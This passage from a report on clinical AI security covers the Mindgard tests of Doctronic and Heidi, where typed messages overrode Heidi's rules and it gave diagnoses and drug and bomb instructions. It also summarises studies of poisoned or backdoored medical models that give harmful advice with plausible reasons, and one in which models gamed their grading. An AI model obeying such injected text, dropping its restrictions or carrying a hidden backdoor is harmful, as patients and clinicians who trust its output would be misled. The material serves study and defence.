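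Such a check covers only the details it compares, and an attacker who can edit the prescription history could defeat it with a false entry. It also can't decide whether a renewal is medically sensible. In Utah, that judgement rests partly on the patient's answers about side effects, which the model gathers and interprets. A misled model could, in principle, recommend renewing a permitted drug at the usual dose for someone who should stop taking it. Pavelle acknowledged that people might try to get improper doses of drugs on the list, but doubted there was much of a black market for cholesterol-lowering statins. That addresses drug-seeking patients, but not an outsider who wants to harm a patient.

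The note to the doctor has no equivalent protection, because it is free text and a program can't check a clinical argument against a list. A doctor who trusts the note may prescribe the planted dose. Mindgard points out that the chatbot's instructions include a promise of a doctor within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to check, and that Doctronic advertises 99.2% agreement with clinicians, which encourages trust. As a safeguard, a human reviewer differs from a drug list because the manipulated text can influence the reviewer.

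The pilot's published results describe how the system treats ordinary patients and do not measure how it behaves under attack. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI referred a case to a doctor instead, physicians considered it overcautious 31% of the time. The figures come from a small sample and the company's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

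By October 2026, Utah had expanded its programme to four AI pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One pilot, from Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Matching a prescription to an earlier one, one of Doctronic's strongest checks, is impossible for a first prescription, but a fixed drug list would still work. The health law scholar Michelle Mello considered most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but warned that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger role (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

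### The Heidi scribe

Heidi is an Australian ambient scribe that more than 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. Its standing instructions forbid it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. On 3 February 2026 Mindgard gave it the notes of an invented patient and asked for a diagnosis. Heidi refused, but it supplied one after a short series of typed messages replaced its restrictions. Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* also reports that Heidi gave instructions for making drugs and bombs and for stealing a patient's identity.

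The refusal makes this test easier to interpret than the Doctronic one because it shows how the tool behaved before the manipulation. The danger is also different because the person typing the messages is a clinician with a legitimate account. The most likely misuse is a tired doctor seeking a quick opinion from a tool that the hospital approved only for notes. Mindgard did not test whether words spoken in a consultation or text in an imported letter, the routes open to an outsider, could have the same effect.

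Accounts differ on who found the flaw. Heidi's head of security told Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, that the company had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard contacted it. Mindgard's timeline largely fits this. The attack worked on 3 February, and Mindgard contacted Heidi on 19 February. When Mindgard sent the details on 23 February, Heidi replied that its new safeguards already blocked the attack. Mindgard confirmed this on 1 March and published on 18 March. Heidi therefore seems to have built the fix without Mindgard's details, but the dates don't show whether it knew of the flaw before 3 February.

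Heidi first replied on 19 February that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, but its security team asked for the details later that day. In March the company issued version 1.0 of a policy that welcomes such reports and explains how to make them (Heidi Health, 2026).

Health New Zealand, the national health service, called the flaw a minor issue that stayed within the test session and put no patient information at risk. Mindgard's account supports this. Health New Zealand also argued that the episode showed the safeguards working, which is harder to accept because the rule against clinical advice failed, even though the test session stayed separate from patient data. Australian media reported that the country's medicines and devices regulator was reviewing the tool.

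### What the testers sell

Mindgard sells AI security testing, and both of its reports support the case for buying it. In the Heidi report, Mindgard argues that New Zealand's expert review, which took eight to ten months, missed the problem because such panels don't attack the systems they assess. That is plausible, but it also helps Mindgard sell its services. The firm's commercial interest shows most in the prominence both reports give to illegal drug recipes, which people can find elsewhere and which matter far less to patients than the note to the doctor.

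Mindgard's interest is a weaker reason to doubt the basic results. Mindgard published screenshots, and Doctronic and Heidi both answered that this behaviour is a known property of LLMs, so they conceded that it happened. The two companies have interests too. Doctronic wants to expand to other states, and the physicians who reviewed its renewals are its employees. Heidi's head of security complained that overstated findings make companies less willing to work with researchers. That may be true, but in both cases the testers had first asked how to report a flaw, and neither company immediately gave a clear answer.

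### The public record of real attacks

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of anyone maliciously manipulating a clinical AI tool in use, or of such an attack injuring a patient. Both Mindgard cases were tests on the firm's own accounts.

Databases of AI incidents are a poor guide here. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories about AI. Its entry on the Utah pilot, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah*, classes the pilot as an incident that has harmed people's health, but names no injured patient and relies on doctors' concerns about what might happen. Counting such entries would exaggerate the harm, and the monitor would miss any attack that never reached the news.

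The absence of reports is some evidence that attackers are not often causing obvious harm. If a run of patients had received dangerous drugs because of one tool, for example, pharmacists, coroners or journalists would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against rare or subtle attacks. To confirm one, somebody has to notice that an answer was wrong, and the hospital or vendor has to have kept exactly what the model read. An investigator must then trace the error to planted text and show that someone put it there on purpose, and the organisation must make the finding public. Clinicians may not even notice that an answer is wrong. In an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, only two of 225 physicians suspected that a model with secret instructions was steering them towards harmful decisions.

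Small numbers also weaken the evidence from Utah. The state's status note records no serious safety incident, but even if people noticed and reported every incident, finding none in 1,000 renewals, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about three in 1,000. A physician also approved each renewal, so the record so far describes the AI and the physician together and can't show how the AI would perform if a doctor checked only a sample.

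## How corrupted training and reference data change a model

Prompt injection works through text that a tool reads during use, so it usually affects one conversation or one patient's record. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data behind a model. The attacker need not be present when a doctor uses the tool, and every hospital that runs the model gets the same fault.

During training, an LLM predicts each next token in a passage, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Pretraining repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning repeats it over a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as patient notes paired with good summaries, to prepare the model for a specific task. False examples change the weights in the same way as true ones. The finished weights contain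 no record of which document caused which change, so nobody can look up a false claim inside a model and delete it.

### Public text used for pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page may contribute to it. The model developer decides what to collect and filter out. A hospital has no influence over any of this.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection that developers often use to train LLMs. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts then rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

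That is a modest rise. If the figure is relative, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers gave about 105. More worryingly, the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical LLMs. These benchmarks mostly contain exam questions from across medicine, so errors on a few targeted topics would hardly change the overall score. Someone would find the fault only by asking about one of those topics and checking the answer against another source.

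Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The researchers also altered their own copy of the data, so they measured the effect of misinformation already in a training set but not how hard it is to insert. A summary by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital group, gives the impression that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. However, their article describes a simulated attack on The Pile, and they can't have retrained GPT-4 because OpenAI doesn't share its weights.

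Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch harmful answers. The method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A conventional program compares the relationships in a model's answer with those in the graph and flags answers that don't match. Because the program checks only the answer, it works the same way whatever caused the error.

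The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of flags were correct, close to the 81.3% in the review. The share would probably be much lower in a hospital, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one hospital answer in 100 were harmful, about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms, and doctors would soon stop reading them.

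The check also cannot detect when a summary omits a diagnosis, because the summary then states nothing false. Attackers may target the graph itself. Researchers build these graphs from medical literature. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether malicious text written by an LLM could corrupt the graphs.

Misinformation of this kind can affect anyone who asks about the targeted topic, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents it takes to plant one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13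 billion weights. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the trigger only made the models write gibberish.

The backdoor didn't take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made large models impractical to poison.

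The finding may not extend to medical misinformation, because the training text contains thousands of accurate pages that contradict a false claim about a common drug but almost no clean pages that mention an invented trigger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

### Hospital data used for fine-tuning

Many people can change fine-tuning data, even though whoever assembles it formally controls it. Clinicians write the notes, technicians label the scans, and vendors may pay contractors to write or grade example answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that organisations typically collect fine-tuning examples through crowdsourcing or from open communities, where vetting is difficult.

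In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 real discharge notes from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. They paired the notes with either sound or harmful responses, then tested the models on 200 other notes. The harmful responses discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, added a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary tests. The table shows how often four of the models gave each recommendation, with the version fine-tuned on clean examples first and the poisoned version second.

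| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | Ultrasound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

Yang and colleagues found altered outputs that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also generated plausible reasons for the bad advice, which makes it harder for a reader to spot.

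Scores on three standard medical benchmarks again mostly changed little. The largest difference was on one benchmark, where the GPT-4o version that recommended the drug combination scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart scored 67.7%. But another version, fine-tuned on clean examples for a different task, scored 61.6% on the same benchmark, so a score that low would not reveal tampering. The version that ordered unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks.

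Testing these models on the targeted question would easily have exposed the manipulation, because no trigger concealed it. A hospital would still need to know how often a model recommended the vaccine before any fine-tuning. At that stage, GPT-4 recommended it for all the test patients and Llama 2 70B for only 8% of them, so a low rate alone doesn't show that anyone has tampered with a model.

This attack needed a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. An insider who altered a few records couldn't have produced the results in the table.

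Simpler changes need far fewer examples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, 2026) tested 12 open models, using 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 to make each model insert a chosen name, such as a country's, into its answers for one type of task. Eleven of the models did so more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configurations, while other tasks showed almost no effect and benchmark scores remained good. The attack worked less well as the required answer got longer. Inserting a name is easier to learn than arguing for the wrong treatment, which probably explains much of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results.

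The reasoning in training examples may be more vulnerable to attack than the facts. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small medical models on examples with corrupted explanations. Accuracy fell on the targeted topics, but attempts to overwrite the models' medical knowledge failed. Checks of a training set therefore need to cover the explanations as well as the answers.

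### Why adding clean data is a poor remedy

A large amount of clean data may not protect a model from a few poisoned records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data containing a backdoor, which made the models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and with Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

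Adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of corrupted data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer only in German had written the lists, and every request for one came from a user with the same name. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. But a model fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones from other users answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not.

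Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every example has the same task and the same name, the model cannot tell which of the two goes with German. Once it sees the task without the name, the name stands out. The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. Mixing clean examples with ones in which an assistant gamed its grading raised the rate of misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt resembled the poisoned examples, but did not change the rate with an ordinary prompt.

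The experiment used small models and no medical data, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger. Even so, a vendor that tested a batch of outside data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by adding the batch to its own good data. Timing also matters, since a backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text only.

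### Ready-made open models

Many developers publish models whose weights anyone can download. A vendor may start from one of these, or from a version that someone else has fine-tuned or compressed, and each person in that chain controls what the next one receives. Yang and colleagues treat this as a realistic route for their attack, in which someone fine-tunes a model with harmful intent and distributes it for others to build on.

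An attacker with access to a model's weights can corrupt it without using training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. An audit of the training data would not reveal this kind of attack.

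Provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has changed it, is hard to establish from the model itself. A digital signature or checksum can prove that a hospital has exactly the file a publisher released, but not that the data used by the publisher or an earlier contributor was clean. A hospital that uses a model through the developer's online service doesn't have the file, so it depends on what its suppliers disclose.

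Yang and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in the weights of Llama 3.3 70B. The largest weights in the part added by fine-tuning grew with the share of poisoned examples. Shrinking them reduced unnecessary X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but helped less on tasks that were easier to corrupt. This sign is useful only with a clean version of the model for comparison, because nobody knows how large a single model's weights should be.

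They also tried rewording the input and checking whether the output stayed the same. This lowered the attack's success rate by an average of about 43 percentage points for poisoned GPT-4o and about 17 for poisoned Llama 3.3. When the models' poisoned training had anticipated the rewording, the reduction was about 10 points for GPT-4o and zero for Llama. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell clean responses from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would get half right, so GPT-4 probably recognised almost none of the malicious responses.

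### Document libraries used for retrieval

Publishers of guidelines and drug information, the vendor that selects documents for a tool's retrieval library, and hospital staff who add local protocols all partly control what the library contains. An altered document affects answers as soon as the tool retrieves it and stops affecting new answers once someone removes it. If the tool logs its sources, an investigator can also identify which answers relied on the document.

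*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured the effect on models that read both images and text. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with no reference library, with a clean one, and with one corrupted by the stronger of two attacks. The ranges cover results from two search programs.

| Task | No library | Clean library | Corrupted library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
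| Chest X-rays, yes/no questions | 67.4% | 89.6% | 77.9–80.4% |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice | 87.4% | 89.6% | 85.9–86.5% |
| Classifying bowel tissue images | 46.7% | 93.3% | 70.6–78.4% |

In two of the three tasks, the model did better with a corrupted library than with none. A hospital that compared the tool before and after adding the library would see an improvement and might conclude that the library was sound. Comparing the tool's performance with that library and with a known clean copy would reveal the loss. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark based on the same principle, which pairs clean exam questions with misleading evidence or reasoning so developers can measure how far the misleading material shifts the answer.

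### How long poisoning might go unnoticed

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) is a threat analysis of how poisoning might unfold inside health systems. It draws on 41 security studies to build eight hypothetical scenarios, covering image readers, clinical LLMs, scheduling agents, scribes and organ allocation, among others. Abtahi rates confidence in five of the scenarios as medium and in three as low.

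Poisoned training data is hard to detect. Training data for clinical AI comes from hundreds of hospitals, clinics and laboratories, and the people who enter it have legitimate access. Each site sees only its own small part. Existing quality checks look for technical faults and mislabelled records, so a well-formed false record would pass. If a poisoned image-reading model missed disease more often in one group of patients, staff could easily mistake the pattern for a known health inequality.

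The problem is worse in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the weights. This protects privacy, but it prevents anyone from inspecting all the data when the shared model goes wrong.

Privacy law also makes coordinated patterns harder to find, because an analyst has to compare records across many patients and often across institutions. US and European rules limit such comparisons, and Abtahi argues that most institutions avoid them for fear of breaking the rules. But the rules permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and Abtahi describes the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than absolute legal barriers. A hospital could therefore plan this monitoring in advance, with a documented legal basis.

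Abtahi estimates that detecting data poisoning would commonly take 6 to 12 months, more than a year in federated learning, and three to five years in organ allocation, where there are few patients and outcomes appear slowly. These are expert judgements, and no one has measured such delays in a real hospital. The claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI also warrants caution, because the supporting table labels the attacks with clinical uses but lists the conditions mostly as laboratory benchmarks on general text and image collections.

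### How far the simulations apply to real products

The simulations leave out several defences that a large model developer has. Many publicly documented training pipelines filter data for quality and safety, while earlier poisoning studies mostly assumed that poisoned examples would not be filtered, according to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026). Developers also train models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive that stage, and they describe earlier evidence on the question as inconclusive. They also say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

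Filters for quality and offensive content probably help less against medical misinformation than against obvious junk, because a fluent article with a wrong dose in it is neither badly written nor offensive. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting documents into the training set, not by the number of documents. As a model developer it has an interest in that view, but the reasoning is sound. Getting documents in may still be easier than it seems. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is 270 times the share that Alber and colleagues corrupted.

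The fine-tuning experiments come closer to what a hospital might do. Yang and colleagues used real clinical notes, and a training set of about 1,000 examples is a realistic size for a local project. A hospital is also unlikely to have a large developer's filters. However, an attacker needs an insider, a compromised account or a role in supplying the data, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of such attacks less than that of poisoning the web. Most hospitals buy AI tools from vendors, so the vendor's training set, which may combine data from many customers, is often the more important one.

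*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for overseeing clinical LLMs, describes prompt injection as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right for outside attackers, because a forged letter can reach a hospital's summariser the day it is sent. A false article on the web may never enter any model's training data, and its author could not easily find out whether it had.

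## Why old devices and software are hard to protect

A clinical AI tool depends on the machines that send it data. An image-analysis tool reads whatever scan the archive holds, and a risk score uses whatever heart rate the bedside monitor reports. Someone who controls one of those machines can change the tool's answer without planting text or poisoning training data. Many of the machines run old software that the hospital cannot fix on its own.

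### What makes a device legacy

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, defines a legacy device as one that "cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats". Age is not part of the definition. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which hospitals and their suppliers share warnings about attacks, says in *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* that a device can become legacy at any time, whenever attackers adopt a technique that nobody can protect it against.

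In practice, old devices are the most likely to fit the definition, because hospital equipment outlasts the support for its software. A scanner or monitor often works for ten years or more. Microsoft released Windows 7 in 2009 and ended general security updates for it in January 2020, so a scanner that a hospital bought with Windows 7 in 2016 had about four years of these updates. The scanner takes equally good images after the updates end, so replacing it is hard to justify. Some designs last much longer. The Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that US agencies warned about in 2025, came on the market around 2005, according to Englert, who writes about medical device security.

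Attackers can exploit an old flaw for as long as vulnerable devices remain in use. In January 2026 they were exploiting an 11-year-old flaw in Telnet, an outdated way of logging in to a machine remotely. Health-ISAC warned in *Active Exploitations of an 11 Year Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability* (2026) that older patient monitors, infusion pumps and laboratory equipment often still use Telnet.

### The steps between a flaw and a fix

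Suppose researchers announce a flaw in a piece of software inside a hospital's only CT scanner. Several things have to happen before the scanner is safe:

1. The hospital finds out whether it has the flaw. Products often contain components from other companies that no inventory lists. When researchers announced a serious flaw in the programming language Java in November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to look for copies bundled inside other companies' products, as Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, reported. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a product, would answer the question quickly, but many older devices came without one.
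2. The manufacturer prepares an update. Hospital engineers usually cannot install the fix that Microsoft or Oracle publishes, because the manufacturer has tested the scanner only in the form it sold, and an untested change might stop it working. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How hospitals, health systems can fix Medtronic device system vulnerability*, John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser to the American Hospital Association, describes hospitals as dependent on manufacturers for patches, which can take a long time to reach every customer. If the operating system is past support, there may be no fix for the manufacturer to adapt.
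3. The hospital takes the scanner out of use to install the update. With no spare, it has to postpone scans or send patients elsewhere, so managers look for a quiet period.
4. Engineers check the scanner before patients use it again. They need to know that measurements have not shifted and that scans still reach the archive under the right name. If an AI tool reads the scans, someone should check that its results have not changed either.
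5. The same people move on to the next device. Security teams in hospitals are often small, and Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a warning that staff fatigue, legacy devices and heavy connectivity together put the sector at risk.

Each step is sensible, because a hospital that skipped the checks could break a working scanner to prevent an attack that might never come. But the delays add up, and attackers can read the announcement on the first day.

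Regulators and police have known about the problem for years. The FBI issued recommendations on unpatched medical devices in 2022, and the American Hospital Association (2022) responded by recalling the 2017 WannaCry attack. Newer rules concentrate on new products. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers what manufacturers should submit before selling a device, so it does little for a monitor that a hospital bought in 2012.

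### How many devices have unpatched flaws

The most quoted recent figures come from companies that sell protection for medical devices and so benefit from high numbers. Claroty made the biggest measurement, analysing 2.25 million connected medical devices and 647,000 other connected machines in 351 hospitals and care organisations for a 2025 report. Of those organisations, 99% had flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to HEAL Security's *Claroty Reports Alarming IoMT, OT Device Risks*.

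The 99% figure does not show whether such flaws are rare or common among devices. The average organisation in the sample had about 6,400 medical devices. Even if only one device in a thousand had such a flaw, and the flaws were scattered evenly, more than 99% of organisations that size would have at least one. The same limitation applies to the finding that 89% of organisations had devices from the riskiest 1%, which Infosecurity Magazine reported under the headline *Nine in Ten Healthcare Organizations Use the Most Vulnerable IoT Devices*.

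Claroty's figure for hospital information systems, which hold patient data, matters more for AI tools because many of these tools read from those systems. Summaries of the report disagree about what the figure means. HEAL Security reports that 20% of the systems contain flaws linked to ransomware, while Infosecurity Magazine describes vulnerable devices as connected to 20% of them. On either reading, a considerable minority of these systems are exposed.

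Percentages of devices are more useful than percentages of organisations. According to other Claroty figures, which HEAL Security summarised, 14% of devices ran operating systems that were no longer supported, and only 13% could run the kind of protection software used on office computers.

The 2026 survey by RunSafe, another security company, covered 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany, according to 24x7's *Hospitals Reject More Medical Devices, Cybersecurity Index Finds*. In the company's announcement on Business Wire, 44% of organisations reported using devices with known, unpatched flaws, and 28% had devices past the end of support. These figures are probably underestimates, since staff can report only the flaws they know about. In the same survey, 57% used AI-enabled medical technology, so many hospitals must already run old devices alongside AI tools.

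RunSafe found that 56% of buyers had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. But devices stay in use for ten years or more, so more secure ones will take a long time to replace those already on the wards.

### What an AI tool takes on trust

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used a machine-learning program to add signs of lung cancer to real CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists read 100 scans, 70 of which the researchers had altered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with false tumours and judged 94% of the patients with erased tumours to be healthy. Even after learning of the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. Leading lung-cancer screening software got every altered scan wrong.

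A warned radiologist can look again at a suspicious nodule, but nothing draws attention to a patch of lung that looks healthy. This probably explains why the warning helped so little with erased tumours. Physicians similarly almost never flagged the AI summaries with missing diagnoses. The study had only three readers, too few for precise percentages. Its share of altered scans was also far higher than any hospital would see, so radiologists in practice would have less reason to doubt any particular image.

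The result for the screening program matters because hospitals often expect the AI tool and the radiologist to catch each other's mistakes. That works when their mistakes are independent, but when both read the same altered scan, they are likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the wrong reading look more certain.

Unlike a forged referral letter, this attack requires access to the hospital's network. Mirsky and colleagues gained that access in a covert test at a working hospital, where they intercepted and altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) later compared several ways to detect such fakes. Detection may always lag behind improvements in image generators. If scanners digitally signed each image, the archive and the AI tool could verify that nobody had changed it, but an old scanner would need an update from its manufacturer to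 do this.

On 30 January 2025, FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned that outsiders might be able to remotely control the Contec CMS8000, which monitors vital signs, and that the device sent patient data outside the hospital when connected to the internet. Its software also contained a backdoor, meaning a hidden way past ordinary software's security, with no trained model involved. According to CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory*, an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at the same time. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* notes that hospitals in both the United States and the European Union use the monitor. Some units are labeled Epsimed MN-120, so an inventory search for "Contec" would miss them.

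The FDA knew of no incident or injury from these flaws. It advised staff to look for differences between the vital signs on the screen and the patient's actual condition. A nurse at the bedside can make that comparison, but a risk score that takes its readings from the monitor cannot, so it would probably stay low if the monitor showed a steady pulse for a patient in shock.

### Isolating devices that nobody can patch

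When a hospital cannot fix a device, it can add protections around it, which security staff call compensating controls. The most important is network segmentation, in which engineers divide the network into zones and firewalls block all traffic between them except a short list of permitted connections. An infusion pump in its own zone might exchange data only with its control server. This would stop an intruder who got in through a receptionist's email from reaching the pump, or one on the pump from reaching the EHR.

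Hospitals can also turn off a vulnerable feature until a fix arrives. Medtronic advised hospitals to disable the messaging service in its Paceart Optima system until they had updated. For the Java flaw, CISA suggested checking and limiting incoming data where an immediate fix was impractical.

Many hospitals have not finished this work. SonicWall, which sells firewalls, reported in 2026 that attackers were targeting medical devices that hospitals could not patch and that shared network segments with clinical systems. SonicWall counted attempts detected by its products, so its figures measure attackers' interest rather than successful break-ins.

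Disconnecting an old device from the network can make patient care harder. Contec's July 2025 patch for the CMS8000 patient monitor removed its networking, so staff can see vital signs only at the bedside. This stops attackers from reaching the monitor over the network, but nurses can no longer watch many patients on a central screen. Staff would also have to type in the readings for any AI risk score that depended on the monitor. The FDA told hospitals that relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and find another.

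Controls that slow staff down may not last. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven compared hospitals with banks. Banks add obstacles such as transaction limits to protect customers, while hospitals relax controls because a delay can hurt a patient. Ward computers therefore stay logged in for a whole shift, and emergency access lets clinicians open any record, subject to a later audit. He added that people work around controls that get in their way. A segmented network with a workaround, such as an unofficial laptop connected to two zones, may be more dangerous than one that everyone knows is open, because the security team believes the zones are separate.

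Hospitals may approve gaps in their network defences so that AI tools can work. A useful record summariser needs notes from the EHR, results from the laboratory system and reports from the image archive, and an agent may also need to write to some of these systems. The hospital adds a firewall exception for each connection. An intruder who takes over the tool's account can then reach all of these systems through connections that the firewalls allow. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, one of the exceptions also allows traffic out of the hospital's network.

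A flaw in remote-access software can expose many hospital systems at once. Vendors and hospital IT staff use BeyondTrust's product to manage medical devices, EHR systems and internal servers remotely. In July 2026, Health-ISAC's *BeyondTrust Patches Critical Authentication Bypass Flaws in Remote Access Software* (2026) warned that flaws in the product let attackers bypass its login. BeyondTrust updated its cloud customers automatically, but nearly 2,000 copies that customers ran themselves remained exposed online.

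Unlike remote-access software, an agent acts on what it reads, which adds a risk. Suppose firewalls separate the mailbox that receives referral letters from the system that orders drugs, but an agent has access to both. A sentence planted in a letter could then lead to a drug order without anyone stealing a password or breaking through a firewall. Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, argues for strict authorisation of AI inside hospital networks. That should mean at least a separate account for each tool, with access only to what its task requires.

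### Finding flaws faster than hospitals can fix them

In 2026 finding flaws became much cheaper. Calif, a US security firm, used AI to find the Java flaw that CISA warned about on 17 November. One researcher found it in an hour and built a working attack in another two hours, and the AI use cost less than $200 in total. Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix on the day of CISA's warning.

Hospitals then began checking their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs. Riggi described them as racing to "patch before they hack" (Inquisitr, *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks*, 2026). Two days after the warning, Kovacs reported that attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw, although nobody had confirmed a success (*Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, 2026). German and Dutch agencies also knew of no successful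 attacks (The Korea Times, *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers*, 2026).

Three hours and $200 is not an estimate of what it would take to break into a hospital. Calif pointed out that there is no universal attack and that each system may require different steps. The episode was also close to the best case for defenders, because a security firm found the flaw and a fix was available the day it became public. But the fix covered only Java itself, so a hospital with an affected copy inside a medical device still had to wait for the manufacturer.

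Attackers can exploit a software flaw before a patch exists. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to exploit an unknown flaw in MONAI Label and take full control of a university server. No patched release existed. Researchers use MONAI Label to mark up medical images for training image-reading AI. An intruder with full control of the server could therefore steal or change training data, so an ordinary software flaw can lead to data poisoning.

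Google announced in October that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw exposing sensitive data in software that hospitals use worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Google did not name the vendor, which is sensible while a flaw is unpatched but leaves hospitals unable to tell whether they are affected.

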